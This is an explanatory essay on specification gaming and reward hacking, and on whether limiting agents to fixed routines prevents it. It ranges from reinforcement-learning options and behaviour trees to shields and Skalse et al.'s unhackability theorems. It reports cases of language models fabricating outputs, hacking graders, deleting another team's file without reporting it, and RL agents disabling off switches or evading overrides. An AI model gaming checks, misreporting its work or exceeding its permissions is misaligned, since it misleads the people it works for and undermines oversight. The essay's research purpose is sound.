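# Can restricting AI agents to fixed behavioural repertoires limit specification gaming?

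## Specification gaming and the proposal to restrict what agents can do

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal wording or scoring of a task without achieving what the task's designer intended. For example, a student can get good marks on a homework assignment by copying the right answers, without learning the material. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) draws on a collection of around 60 examples in AI systems, including a robot arm that was supposed to learn to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block upside down, which raised that face without any stacking. When an agent games a reward or a measurement, researchers usually call the behaviour reward hacking, and many use the two terms interchangeably.

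Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most numerical reward. The result is a policy, a complete rule for what the agent does in each situation it can meet. The true reward is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it, and the proxy is the score the agent receives instead. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the true reward as $r^*$ and the proxy as $\tilde{r}$, and call the proxy misspecified when it fails to preserve the order of preference that $r^*$ sets. A proxy with inaccurate values can still be useful, provided it doesn't score the worse of two outcomes higher.

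*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained on CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats round a course and earn points by hitting targets along the way. The researchers assumed that the points would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon and drove in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The game score is the proxy, finishing quickly is the true reward, and circling the lagoon is a policy that does very well on the proxy and fails completely on the true reward.

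Designers can sometimes prevent this by rewarding the real goal, such as finishing the race, but often that goal is too rare or too vague to train on. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game in which victory is easy to detect but so uncommon that an agent rewarded only for winning gets no usable signal. Researchers therefore trained agents on the game's score, and many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there indefinitely. The paper also points out that the boat's circling depended on the course as well as the reward, because the targets reappeared and there was a lagoon to circle in. With a different layout, the same faulty reward would probably have done no harm. The failure therefore depends as much on what an agent can do in its surroundings as on how it is scored.

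Language-model agents, which act by writing text and issuing commands to other software, fail in similar ways. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models a set of small data-entry tasks, each described in its own file. One file, which should have held an article to summarize, was empty. The models had information showing that a loose automatic check would look only for an answer to every task in roughly the right format. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 detected that the article was missing, read the scoring program, and made up a summary. It could at any point have taken the honest course of leaving the entry out or reporting the gap.

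Unlike the boat agent, which had no general knowledge of what races are for, language models can often tell when they are gaming a task. The evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's model o3 on programming tasks and described the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one run, o3 was asked to write a fast piece of code, but instead it found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed and returned that. When METR then asked whether the plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, adding instructions not to cheat made almost no difference.

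Those are 2025 models. The best current ones do better, though results vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an AI security company's public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without mentioning it. Rates also vary considerably with the set-up. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33% of agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work.

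### Goodhart's law

The general problem is older than AI. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that an observed statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The looser modern version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or machines optimize the measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A remedy that works against one of them may not work against another.

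Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. If the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, picking the highest proxy value selects partly for the goal and partly for lucky noise. When the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate who scores ten points above average on the proxy is on average only five points above average on the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players are better on the whole, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

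In the extremal variant, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure, so storm damage estimates based on its readings will be badly wrong in the worst storms.

Causal Goodhart arises when acting on a system changes the relationship that made the proxy informative. For example, if a planner uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills and builds many in one place, the windmills slow the wind and the model's predictions are no longer accurate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training hard against a learned score, gives an AI example. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long, but a system that selects for length then gets longer answers that are no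 better.

The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. The standard illustration, possibly apocryphal, is the bounty that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, which led some people to breed cobras. In machine learning, the equivalent is an agent that manipulates its own score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this variant aside in 2022 on the grounds that the models involved were not powerful enough for it. By 2025, METR had observed o3 replacing the program that graded its work with one that always returned a perfect score.

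Manheim and Garrabrant add that the size of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy. Krakovna and colleagues make the same observation about learning algorithms. Given a slightly wrong specification, a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would miss, and the weaker one may land closer to what the designer meant. This suggests that some of the harm comes from the breadth of the search, and that narrowing the search might reduce the harm even if the score remains just as flawed.

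### Running routines instead of searching

Most current language-model agents are open-ended, meaning that they compose their own steps from general tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to pursue an objective. The proposal is to replace such an agent with one that runs routines, which are patterns of steps that start as a unit and normally run to the end. An agent's repertoire is the set of routines it is able or permitted to perform. In each situation, this kind of agent picks a routine and carries it out instead of looking for whatever sequence of actions would raise its score.

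For the data-entry job with the empty file, an agent built on routines might have four of them: open the next task file, summarize an article, record an answer, and report a problem to a person. The last is an escalation routine, which lets the agent stop and hand the case over. None of these routines opens the scoring program. Whether the agent still games its task depends on four components, which can fail separately.

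A fixed repertoire determines which actions an agent can take. METR found that o3 cheated more than 43 times as often on tasks where it could see the entire scoring function as on a larger group of tasks where it generally could not. METR notes that the first group may also have been harder and that its agents ran there with different supporting software, so the figure does not isolate the effect of seeing the scoring function. Still, given this difference, access to the scorer is an obvious thing to leave out of a repertoire.

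The selection rule determines which routine runs now. It may be a fixed link from situation to routine (if the file is empty, report it), a classifier trained on examples, or a search for the routine with the best expected score. If it is a search, the agent still optimises the proxy, but with fewer options. For example, a boat that picks routines by points can still circle the lagoon if its repertoire includes "drive to the nearest target".

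Execution is what happens inside a routine once it has started, and a routine can allow a lot of freedom at this stage. "Record an answer" may be a dozen lines of ordinary code that do the same thing every time, but "summarize an article" is probably a call to a language model, which can write anything. If the selection rule sends the model an empty file by mistake, the model may invent a summary, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did, while staying within the repertoire.

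Versions of the proposal also differ in who can add, change or remove routines, and on what evidence. An engineer might review the list twice a year, or the agent might save and reuse whatever scripts have scored well. In the second case, the search for a high score continues on a slower timescale.

A system can have some parts fixed and others not. In an automated telephone menu, all four are fixed. An assistant that chooses freely from an approved list of tools has a fixed repertoire but a flexible selection rule. An agent that writes its own tools may have nothing fixed except the format in which it stores them. Whether fixed routines prevent gaming therefore depends on which parts are fixed and who fixes them.

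Removing some of an agent's possible actions has worked in at least one serious engineering problem. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained to control the magnetic coils that hold plasma in place inside a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. The agent kept the plasma stable, but it used coils meant for another purpose and put heavy mechanical strain on the equipment. No engineer would have used the coils that way, and nobody had thought to rule it out. The team removed those coils from the agent's available actions, retrained it, and got stable plasma without the strain. The result is encouraging, but the agent still searched freely over the remaining coils, so the team had narrowed its actions without restricting it to fixed routines. The team also knew which coils to remove only because the agent had already used them.

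### Other remedies, and what restriction costs

The more familiar remedy is to improve the score. For the Lego task, this means also requiring the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. When designers can't list every condition, they can learn the reward from human judgements instead, as OpenAI suggested after the boat race. But agents often find ways to exploit those judgements too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp objects using human ratings. Instead of taking hold of the object, it learned to place itself in front of the camera, where it looked to the human raters as if it had a grip.

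A second remedy is to train agents to have better motives, so that they don't game their tasks even when they can. It is natural to hope this will work for language models, because they so often recognise cheating. The evidence is mixed. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, the trained model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. METR also warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

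Restricting an agent to fixed routines leaves the score flawed and the motives unknown, but is meant to make both matter less. Wang and colleagues describe three drivers of reward hacking: the compression of a rich human goal into a simple score, the strength of the search for high values of that score, and the way models and their evaluators adapt to each other. The restriction targets the strength of the search. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives this approach some theoretical encouragement by showing that whether a proxy is unhackable depends on which policies are available. A proxy is unhackable if it and the true reward never rank two available policies in opposite orders.

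Dharna and colleagues describe many agents that got around limits their designers had thought secure, and they conclude that a capable optimizer treats a guardrail as one more feature of its environment. This objection applies to fixed repertoires because they are also guardrails. A repertoire may be a better guardrail than most, because an agent with four routines has far fewer ways to probe a boundary than an agent with a command line, but that advantage shrinks as the routines become more numerous and more general.

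Restricting agents to a fixed repertoire also stops them from inventing new solutions. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which broke the conventions human players learn and helped to win the game. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped Lego block on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions, and say there is no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad. A repertoire based on what experts already do would have excluded both the move and the block flip.

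Organizations are the natural comparison because they have long faced this trade-off. A firm cannot observe everything it cares about, so it pays people on measures such as sales or cases closed, and those people have aims of their own. It deals with this partly through procedures, such as how to process a refund or who must countersign a payment. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built a theory of the firm around such routines. However, METR has had people attempt its tasks for pay that depended on their scores, and it knows of only one who cheated in the way the models do, though a few started their timers late. If people mostly hold back for reasons that have little to do with procedure, such as conscience or fear of dismissal, then good behaviour in a well-run office is weaker evidence for routines than it appears.

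## How an agent is confined to a set of routines

Software engineers can build an agent that has no means of acting outside its procedures, whereas an office manager can't physically stop an employee from ignoring a written procedure. Engineers were building such agents long before language models existed, and it is easiest to see what is fixed in the older designs.

### Options

In reinforcement learning, the standard formal version of a routine is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) set out in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option has three parts, written $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $I$ contains the situations in which the option may start, $\pi$ is the policy the agent follows while the option runs, and $\beta$ gives the probability that the option stops in each situation the agent reaches. For "open the door", $I$ contains the situations with a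 door, $\pi$ is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and $\beta$ is 1 once the door is open. A single action is an option that lasts one step.

An agent that works with options picks one that can start in the current situation, follows it until that option ends, and then picks again. Sutton and colleagues wanted options to speed up learning and planning, not to make agents safer. In many of their experiments the agent kept its single-step actions alongside the options, so it could still do everything it could do before. Options confine an agent only if the designer removes the single-step actions.

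In one of their experiments, an agent moved around a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. It had eight options, each of which took it to one of the exits of a room. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with these options alone produced a complete and optimal policy after two rounds of calculation. After the same two rounds, planning with single steps had worked out what to do only in the cells within two steps of the goal. But when the researchers moved the goal to the middle of a room, no plan made of hallway options could reliably reach it. A learning agent with only those options got there when a random slip on the way between hallways landed it on the right cell.

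Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected reward an agent can get from situation $s$ using all its actions, and $V^*_O(s)$ the highest it can get using only the options in a set $O$. Then $V^*_O(s) \le V^*(s)$. This holds for any reward, including a flawed proxy. Any reward lost through the restriction might have come from gaming or from doing the job well.

Sutton and colleagues also show that an agent can do better if it may abandon an option partway through whenever switching looks more valuable. This is sensible if the reward is right, but if the reward is a bad proxy, it weakens the confinement, because the agent again consults its score at every step instead of following the option to its end.

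The same structure has carried over to language-model agents. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reusable "skills" for these agents, defines a skill by a condition for using it, a policy, a condition for stopping, and an interface. The interface is the new part, and it gives the routine a name and a list of arguments, which are the details the agent fills in when it calls the routine, such as which file to open.

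### Behaviour trees

A behaviour tree specifies in advance how the next routine is chosen, which options leave open. Game developers invented these trees to control computer characters, and roboticists later adopted them. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017) give the standard account in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*. At regular intervals the root sends a signal, called a tick, down through the branches. Each node that receives a tick returns success, failure or running. The nodes at the ends of the branches either carry out an action or check a condition. Most of the others are sequence nodes or fallback nodes. A sequence node ticks its children from left to right, stops if one fails or is still running, and succeeds only if they all succeed. A fallback node also ticks its children from left to right, but it moves on only when a child fails, and it succeeds as soon as one succeeds.

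Their example is a robot that has to put a ball in a bin. The tree first checks whether the robot has located the ball. It hasn't, so the tick passes to "find ball". Once the camera detects the ball, that check succeeds and the tick moves on to whether the ball is close. It isn't, so the robot approaches the ball. Suppose somebody then knocks the ball onto the floor while the robot is carrying it to the bin. On the next tick the "ball close" check fails, and the robot approaches the ball again. The robot never compares scores, and the designer has fixed the selection rule as well as the repertoire.

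The drawback of handwritten rules is that the designer has to think of every case. *AI Agent Systems*, a 2026 survey, calls them brittle for this reason and describes the usual compromise, in which a language model proposes actions and rules or behaviour trees enforce the limits. In *CommandSwarm* (2026), a language model writes the tree itself for a swarm of robots, deciding how to arrange actions from a fixed list. Because a tree has a simple structure, ordinary software can read it and reject it if it contains an action that isn't on the list.

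*BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) keeps the behaviour trees fixed and lets the model choose among them. The benchmark agent has eight skills: query a memory of the scene, survey the surroundings, navigate, take a photograph, press, push, report a finding, and submit the finished task. Before a physical skill starts, software checks its preconditions, for example that the target's location is known. Further checks run on every tick and can stop the robot without waiting for the model if the robot loses track of its position. The software then tells the model what went wrong, and the model can retry, do something else, or report that it is stuck. The model can't edit the skills or turn off the checks, so developers can test the skills separately from whichever model will choose among them. Hübel and colleagues ran the whole system on board a four-legged robot, so this is a working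 version of something close to the proposal, though the model still chooses freely among the skills.

### Workflows and action selectors

For systems that work with software and text, the usual distinction between workflows and agents comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers. In a workflow, code written in advance sets the path and language models fill in the steps, whereas in what the guide calls an agent, the model directs its own process and decides which tools to use. In a simple workflow, a model might write an outline, code might check it against certain criteria, and a model might then write the document. In another, a model might classify a customer's message as a general question, a refund request or a technical problem, and code might then send it to the matching procedure.

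Some of the designs Anthropic lists as workflows are much less fixed than these. In one, a central model breaks the task into subtasks that nobody defined beforehand and hands them to other models. In another, one model writes a draft and revises it repeatedly in response to a second model's evaluations. The second model may also decide whether another round is needed. This loop amounts to a small search for drafts that the evaluator rates highly, and the drafts may come to suit the evaluator better than they suit the reader.

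An agent can still game its task when the order of its steps is fixed. Jiang and colleagues describe a programming workflow in which the agent must write tests, then write the code and revise it until the tests pass. The agent can't skip or reorder these steps, which rules out some shortcuts. But it could write tests so easy that almost any code would pass them.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the action-selector pattern, in which the model only reads a request and picks from a list of predefined actions. Nothing that those actions return goes back to the model. A customer-service bot might be able to give the customer only a link to their last order, the password settings or the payment settings, so if the model chooses badly, the customer gets an unhelpful link.

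A looser version, plan-then-execute, lets the model write its own list of steps, but the list must be final before the model reads any outside data. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the model plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. Text in the calendar cannot add a third step, but it can still change the email's contents.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues designed these patterns against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a document or message that the model will read. Specification gaming comes from the agent's pursuit of a score and needs no attacker, so keeping hostile text away from the agent doesn't help much. The assumption that the model may choose badly still applies, as does the decision to limit what a bad choice can do. The drawback is that somebody has to build every action by hand. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues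 also concede that, for an assistant that organizes files, a fixed set of commands mostly loses the benefit of having a language model.

### Menus and filters

An agent can be confined by a menu, which offers it only approved actions, or by a filter, which lets it propose any action and overrides forbidden ones. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) built a "shield" that can work either way. It uses a precise statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment to work out which actions could make a violation unavoidable. If a car is heading for a cliff, for example, the shield has to make it brake early enough to stop before the edge. The shield can act before the agent chooses, by listing the safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one.

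Both versions permit everything that the safety statement doesn't rule out, which matters more for gaming than where the shield sits. For example, a shield against collisions would have stopped the racing boat that circled a lagoon for points from hitting other boats, but it would still have let the boat circle. To prevent that, someone would have had to anticipate the circling and describe it. A repertoire of approved routines can exclude circling even if nobody anticipated it, as long as no combination of the routines produces it.

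Agents with filters can perform well. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) compared three methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a small drone: restricting the agent to safe actions, replacing each unsafe action with a safe one, and moving each unsafe action to the nearest safe one. All three kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. But the safety guarantees depend on a model that covers everything relevant to safety in the system. Engineers can write such a model for a pendulum, but it is hard to see how they would write one for a rule such as "don't make up a summary".

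Filters also interact with what the agent has learned. A filter that steps in only at the last moment can leave a system oscillating along the edge of the safe region, according to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents trained with a shield learned a nearly optimal strategy within its limits. Agents that received a shield only after training had sometimes learned a strategy that conflicted with it, so its corrections reduced their performance more.

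That is a reason to impose the limits during training, but an agent may then learn to get around them. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that whether it does depends on the learning algorithm. Some learn as if nobody were overriding their actions, and others learn to avoid the overrides.

In the main test, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In either, it can do the job or exploit a flaw in the reward, and exploiting the flaw always earns one more point. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks how its policy behaves in the simulation and aborts the run if the policy exploits the flaw there. With Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates each action's value by assuming the agent will act optimally afterwards, the agent kept choosing the real task and trying to exploit the flaw, so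 the supervisor kept aborting the run. With a version of Sarsa, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, it chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there. With evolution strategies, which adjust the whole policy to raise total reward, it learned to do the job in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Each algorithm produced the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs.

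Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that kept getting caught are the best of these, since their failures make the flawed reward obvious. But ignoring overrides also has drawbacks. In two further tests, the algorithms that ignored overrides left their off switch alone, as they should, but also drank a bottle of whisky that made their later actions erratic. The algorithms that took overrides into account avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch.

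These are tiny artificial worlds, and they don't show which pattern a large language model would follow, but they are relevant to designing a menu. Langlois and Everitt's mathematical model also covers menus that vary with the situation. An agent that adapts to restrictions has a reason to steer towards situations with longer menus, and using the same menu in every situation removes that reason.

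### Why a short list may confine very little

Even if an engineer has checked each of an agent's routines and found it harmless, the agent can still get around the restriction by combining routines, passing them unexpected arguments, or using a routine that is too general.

Composition is the easiest of these to underestimate. As Sutton and colleagues note, running one option and then another amounts to a new option. With twenty routines there are $20^5 = 3{,}200{,}000$ sequences of five, and the engineer has checked none of them as sequences. The agent has far more possible plans if it can look at the result of each routine before choosing the next. If each routine has two possible results, a complete rule for five steps has to specify a choice at $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31$ points, which gives $20^{31}$ rules, or about $2 \times 10^{40}$. Making the agent commit to its plan in advance reduces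 the number to 3.2 million.

Many of those sequences will do nothing or do the same thing as another, but even a very short list of commands can allow a harmful one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that has committed to using just two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Each is harmless alone, but together they are enough to search for sensitive files and put them on a public network drive.

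Arguments that accept any text loosen the restriction more than sequences of routines do. A database query is still a narrow routine if the agent can fill in only an order number, but much less so if it can enter any text. Using the 95 printable ASCII characters, a 100-character field can hold $95^{100}$ different strings, or roughly $10^{198}$, which is far more than the number of possible sequences.

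*BT-Agent* shows how this arises even in a careful design. Most of its skills take specific inputs, such as an object or a camera, but "report" and "submit" accept free text. The preconditions apply to the physical skills, so a model could probably report that an object is missing without looking for it. In one run, Hübel and colleagues gave a small model the same skills within a simpler agent design and told it to press a series of panels. It visited the panels, pressed none of them, and submitted the task as finished. This was probably incompetence, but an agent could do the same thing to game the task.

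Designers can close some of these holes by restricting what an argument may contain. To find invoices safely, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a separate model read each file and answer only yes or no. A malicious file can then do no more than get itself wrongly counted as an invoice. This doesn't work when the task is to write something, such as a summary, because the output has to be free text, which a model can make up.

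The last way confinement can fail is through a routine that can do nearly anything. If one routine on the list runs any code the agent writes, the list hardly restricts the agent. Much of the recent work on agent skills includes such a routine. In late 2025, Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced skills as folders of instructions and scripts that a model loads when they seem relevant. To use the skill for filling in PDF forms, the model opens the instructions with Bash, a general-purpose command line, which it can still use afterwards. Anthropic had by then moved away from building specialized agents, each with its own tools. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) describes the supporting software as "simple as bash and a filesystem".

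This is a reasonable way to make an agent more competent, which is what Anthropic wanted, but it doesn't confine the agent. The field is heading the same way, and *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports rapid convergence on reusable skills. Jiang and colleagues describe OpenClaw, a popular agent framework with four core tools: read, write, edit and bash. That list is half as long as the one in *BT-Agent*, but it lets the agent do almost anything a person could do at the same computer.

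### Telling a real repertoire from a nominal one

The length of the list is therefore a poor guide. A better test is to imagine replacing the model with a hostile operator who cares only about the score. The operator may call the routines in any order, with any arguments the software will accept. If the operator couldn't do something the repertoire is supposed to prevent, such as opening the scoring program, the repertoire is real in that respect. If the only obstacle is that the model probably wouldn't try, it is nominal. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues take much the same approach to security, aiming for systems that stay safe even when the language model inside them is vulnerable.

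A quicker check is to delete a routine and see whether the agent can still achieve the same effect. If "press" is deleted, the robot in *BT-Agent* has no routine for pressing a button, whereas an agent that loses its PDF skill but has a command line can write its own script to fill in a PDF form.

A repertoire can block some effects and not others. The customer-service bot's three actions rule out almost anything one might worry about. The data-entry agent, with its four routines, can't open the scoring program but can still invent a summary. Even when an agent can do nothing outside its approved routines, one of those routines can itself be the gaming behaviour, as "drive to the nearest target" would be for the racing boat.

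## When a smaller set of policies makes gaming impossible

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, introduced the idea of an unhackable proxy and worked out how far restricting an agent's policies can secure one. (Their paper also circulates with "Gaming" in place of "Hacking" in the title.)

Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under two reward functions. The two are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

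$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Ties don't count as reversals, so a reward that gives every policy the same value is unhackable with respect to any other reward. The paper calls such a reward trivial. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies identically, including ties, and equivalent rewards are also unhackable with respect to each other. The interesting question is whether a proxy can fall between these two cases, for example by leaving out some of what the designer wants while still being safe to optimize.

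The paper's main example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A plan is a list of ones and zeros, so [1, 0, 1] means cleaning the attic and the kitchen. Its reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms cleaned. Suppose the owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], but the proxy reward counts only the attic, [1, 0, 0].

| Plan | Proxy | True reward |
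|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 1 | 2 |
| Attic and kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| All rooms | 1 | 3 |

These eight plans make 28 pairs, and the two rewards rank exactly one pair in opposite orders. Cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen on the proxy reward, but lower on the true reward. One such pair is enough to make the rewards hackable.

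The proxy [1, 1, 0] also leaves out the kitchen, yet it is unhackable over all eight plans. Skalse and colleagues suggest that omitting details is fine if together they matter less than any single detail that remains. This rule of thumb can fail. If the true reward is [1, 1.1, 0.5] and the proxy is [1, 1.1, 0], the bedroom alone beats the attic and kitchen together by 1.1 to 1 on the proxy, but loses by 1.1 to 1.5 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues concede in their appendix that there is no obvious simple rule even for this robot, and that the designer has to compare every pair of sets of rooms.

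### A repertoire of nested plans

Now restrict the robot to four plans: nothing; the attic; the attic and bedroom; all rooms. Each plan contains the one before it. For any reward $[r_1, r_2, r_3]$ with no negative entries,

$$0 \;\le\; r_1 \;\le\; r_1 + r_2 \;\le\; r_1 + r_2 + r_3.$$

Every such reward ranks the four plans in the same order, apart from ties, so the attic-only proxy is now unhackable. So is every other non-negative proxy, however badly it reflects what the owner wants.

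This depends on the plans being nested. Suppose a repertoire has one plan that covers the attic but not the kitchen, and another that covers the kitchen but not the attic. A proxy that counts only the attic and a true reward that counts only the kitchen will rank the two plans in opposite orders. A repertoire is therefore safe for all non-negative rewards only if, for any two of its plans, one covers every room the other covers. With three rooms, the largest such repertoire has four of the eight possible plans, and with ten rooms it has 11 of 1,024.

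An unhackable proxy may still leave the job unfinished. Under the attic-only proxy, the robot's last three plans tie, so it may stop after the attic and earn a true reward of 1 out of 3. A proxy that rewarded only the kitchen would work much better, because the only permitted plan that reaches the kitchen covers the whole house. In that case, the repertoire contains information about the job that the proxy doesn't.

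The drawback is that the robot can't clean only the kitchen. With unlimited time and battery this wouldn't matter, since cleaning everything is always among the best plans when no reward is negative. But suppose the robot has only enough charge for one room, and the reward is 3 for cleaning the kitchen and 1 for any other room. An unrestricted robot could clean the kitchen for a reward of 3, while the restricted robot can only clean the attic for a reward of 1.

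The guarantee holds only if cleaning a room never makes things worse, as the designer assumed. If a guest is asleep in the attic, the true reward might become [−3, 1, 1]. The four plans are then worth 0, −3, −2 and −1, so the robot should do nothing, but doing nothing still comes last on the attic-only proxy, which makes the pair hackable again. A robot with all eight plans and the right reward would clean only the other two rooms and earn 2, but the restricted repertoire doesn't include that plan.

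### Why large sets of policies leave room for gaming

An agent that acts over many steps has far more policies than the robot, but its reward adds up in the same way. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the number of times a policy can expect to take action $a$ in situation $s$, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$F^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)\Big], \qquad J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a).$$

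These numbers are the policy's visit counts. If a policy is a shopping basket, its visit counts are the quantities of each item, the reward function is the price list, and $J$ is the total bill. $J$ is linear in the visit counts, meaning that each item adds its price times its quantity, whatever else is in the basket.

Linearity makes it very hard for two different rewards to be unhackable. We can treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward as an arrow that ranks the points by how far they lie along it. If two arrows point in different directions, some step from one point to another goes forwards along one arrow and backwards along the other. If the agent's policies include both ends of that step, the pair of rewards is hackable.

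Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, over any set of policies that contains an open set, two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial must be equivalent. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in the action probabilities. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, but nothing about how the environment works.

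To prove it, they start from a policy inside the open set and show that the visit counts of neighbouring policies fill a small region around it in every available direction. Under each reward, the points that tie with this policy form a flat surface. If the two surfaces cross, some neighbour scores higher than the policy under one reward and lower under the other, so the pair is hackable. If the surfaces coincide, the rewards' agreement in the small region extends to the whole set by linearity. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem using the directions in which each reward increases fastest.

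The cleaning robot runs into this problem once it can clean each room with any probability. The proxy [1, 1, 0], which was safe over the eight fixed plans, becomes hackable. Suppose the robot cleans the attic and bedroom with probability 0.4 each and the kitchen with probability 0.8. Its expected true reward is 1.6 and its expected proxy score is 0.8. If it changes all three probabilities to 0.5, its expected proxy score rises to 1 but its expected true reward falls to 1.5.

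Restricting an agent to good policies doesn't help, because the policies that score within a small margin of the best still contain an open set. So do the policies that nearly always take the same action in a given situation. Skalse's later blog summary of the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, extends this to policies sufficiently close to a trusted one. The theory therefore doesn't rule out gaming by an agent that may deviate slightly from an approved routine in any direction.

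### What finite sets guarantee

A finite set of policies contains no open set, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply. Theorem 2 shows that if a finite set contains at least two policies with different visit counts, then for any true reward there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable with respect to the true reward but not equivalent to it.

The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative without passing through a trivial reward. By the end, every preference has reversed, and no preference can reverse without first becoming a tie. The proxy is the reward at the first point where the ranking changes. It ties some policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it doesn't reverse any preferences.

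*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small error in Theorem 2. With only two policies, a non-trivial proxy must rank one above the other, so if the true reward also ranks them unequally, the two rankings are either identical or opposite. The same problem arises whenever all the visit counts lie on a single line. Excluding that case repairs the theorem and would rule out few realistic repertoires.

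The theorem guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but the designer's proxy may not be one. For example, the attic-only proxy is hackable over the robot's eight plans, even though they are a finite set. The proof also builds the safe proxy from the true reward, which the designer usually can't write down. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* calls the finite-set result "unlikely to be very helpful in practice", because it essentially relies on small changes to the true reward. For the cleaning robot, [1, 1, 0.99] is enough of a change to give a safe proxy. The paper's judgement is a little harsh, since [1, 1, 0] is also a safe proxy and leaves out a whole room, but the designer would have to know a good deal about the true reward to be sure of that.

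A finite set can also be large. If a problem has 20 situations with five actions in each, there are $5^{20}$ deterministic policies, or about 95 trillion. They include every way of cheating that is possible without randomizing. Theorem 2 applies to this set as well as to the robot's four nested plans. Those plans were safe for every non-negative proxy because they were nested, which is a much stronger property than being finite.

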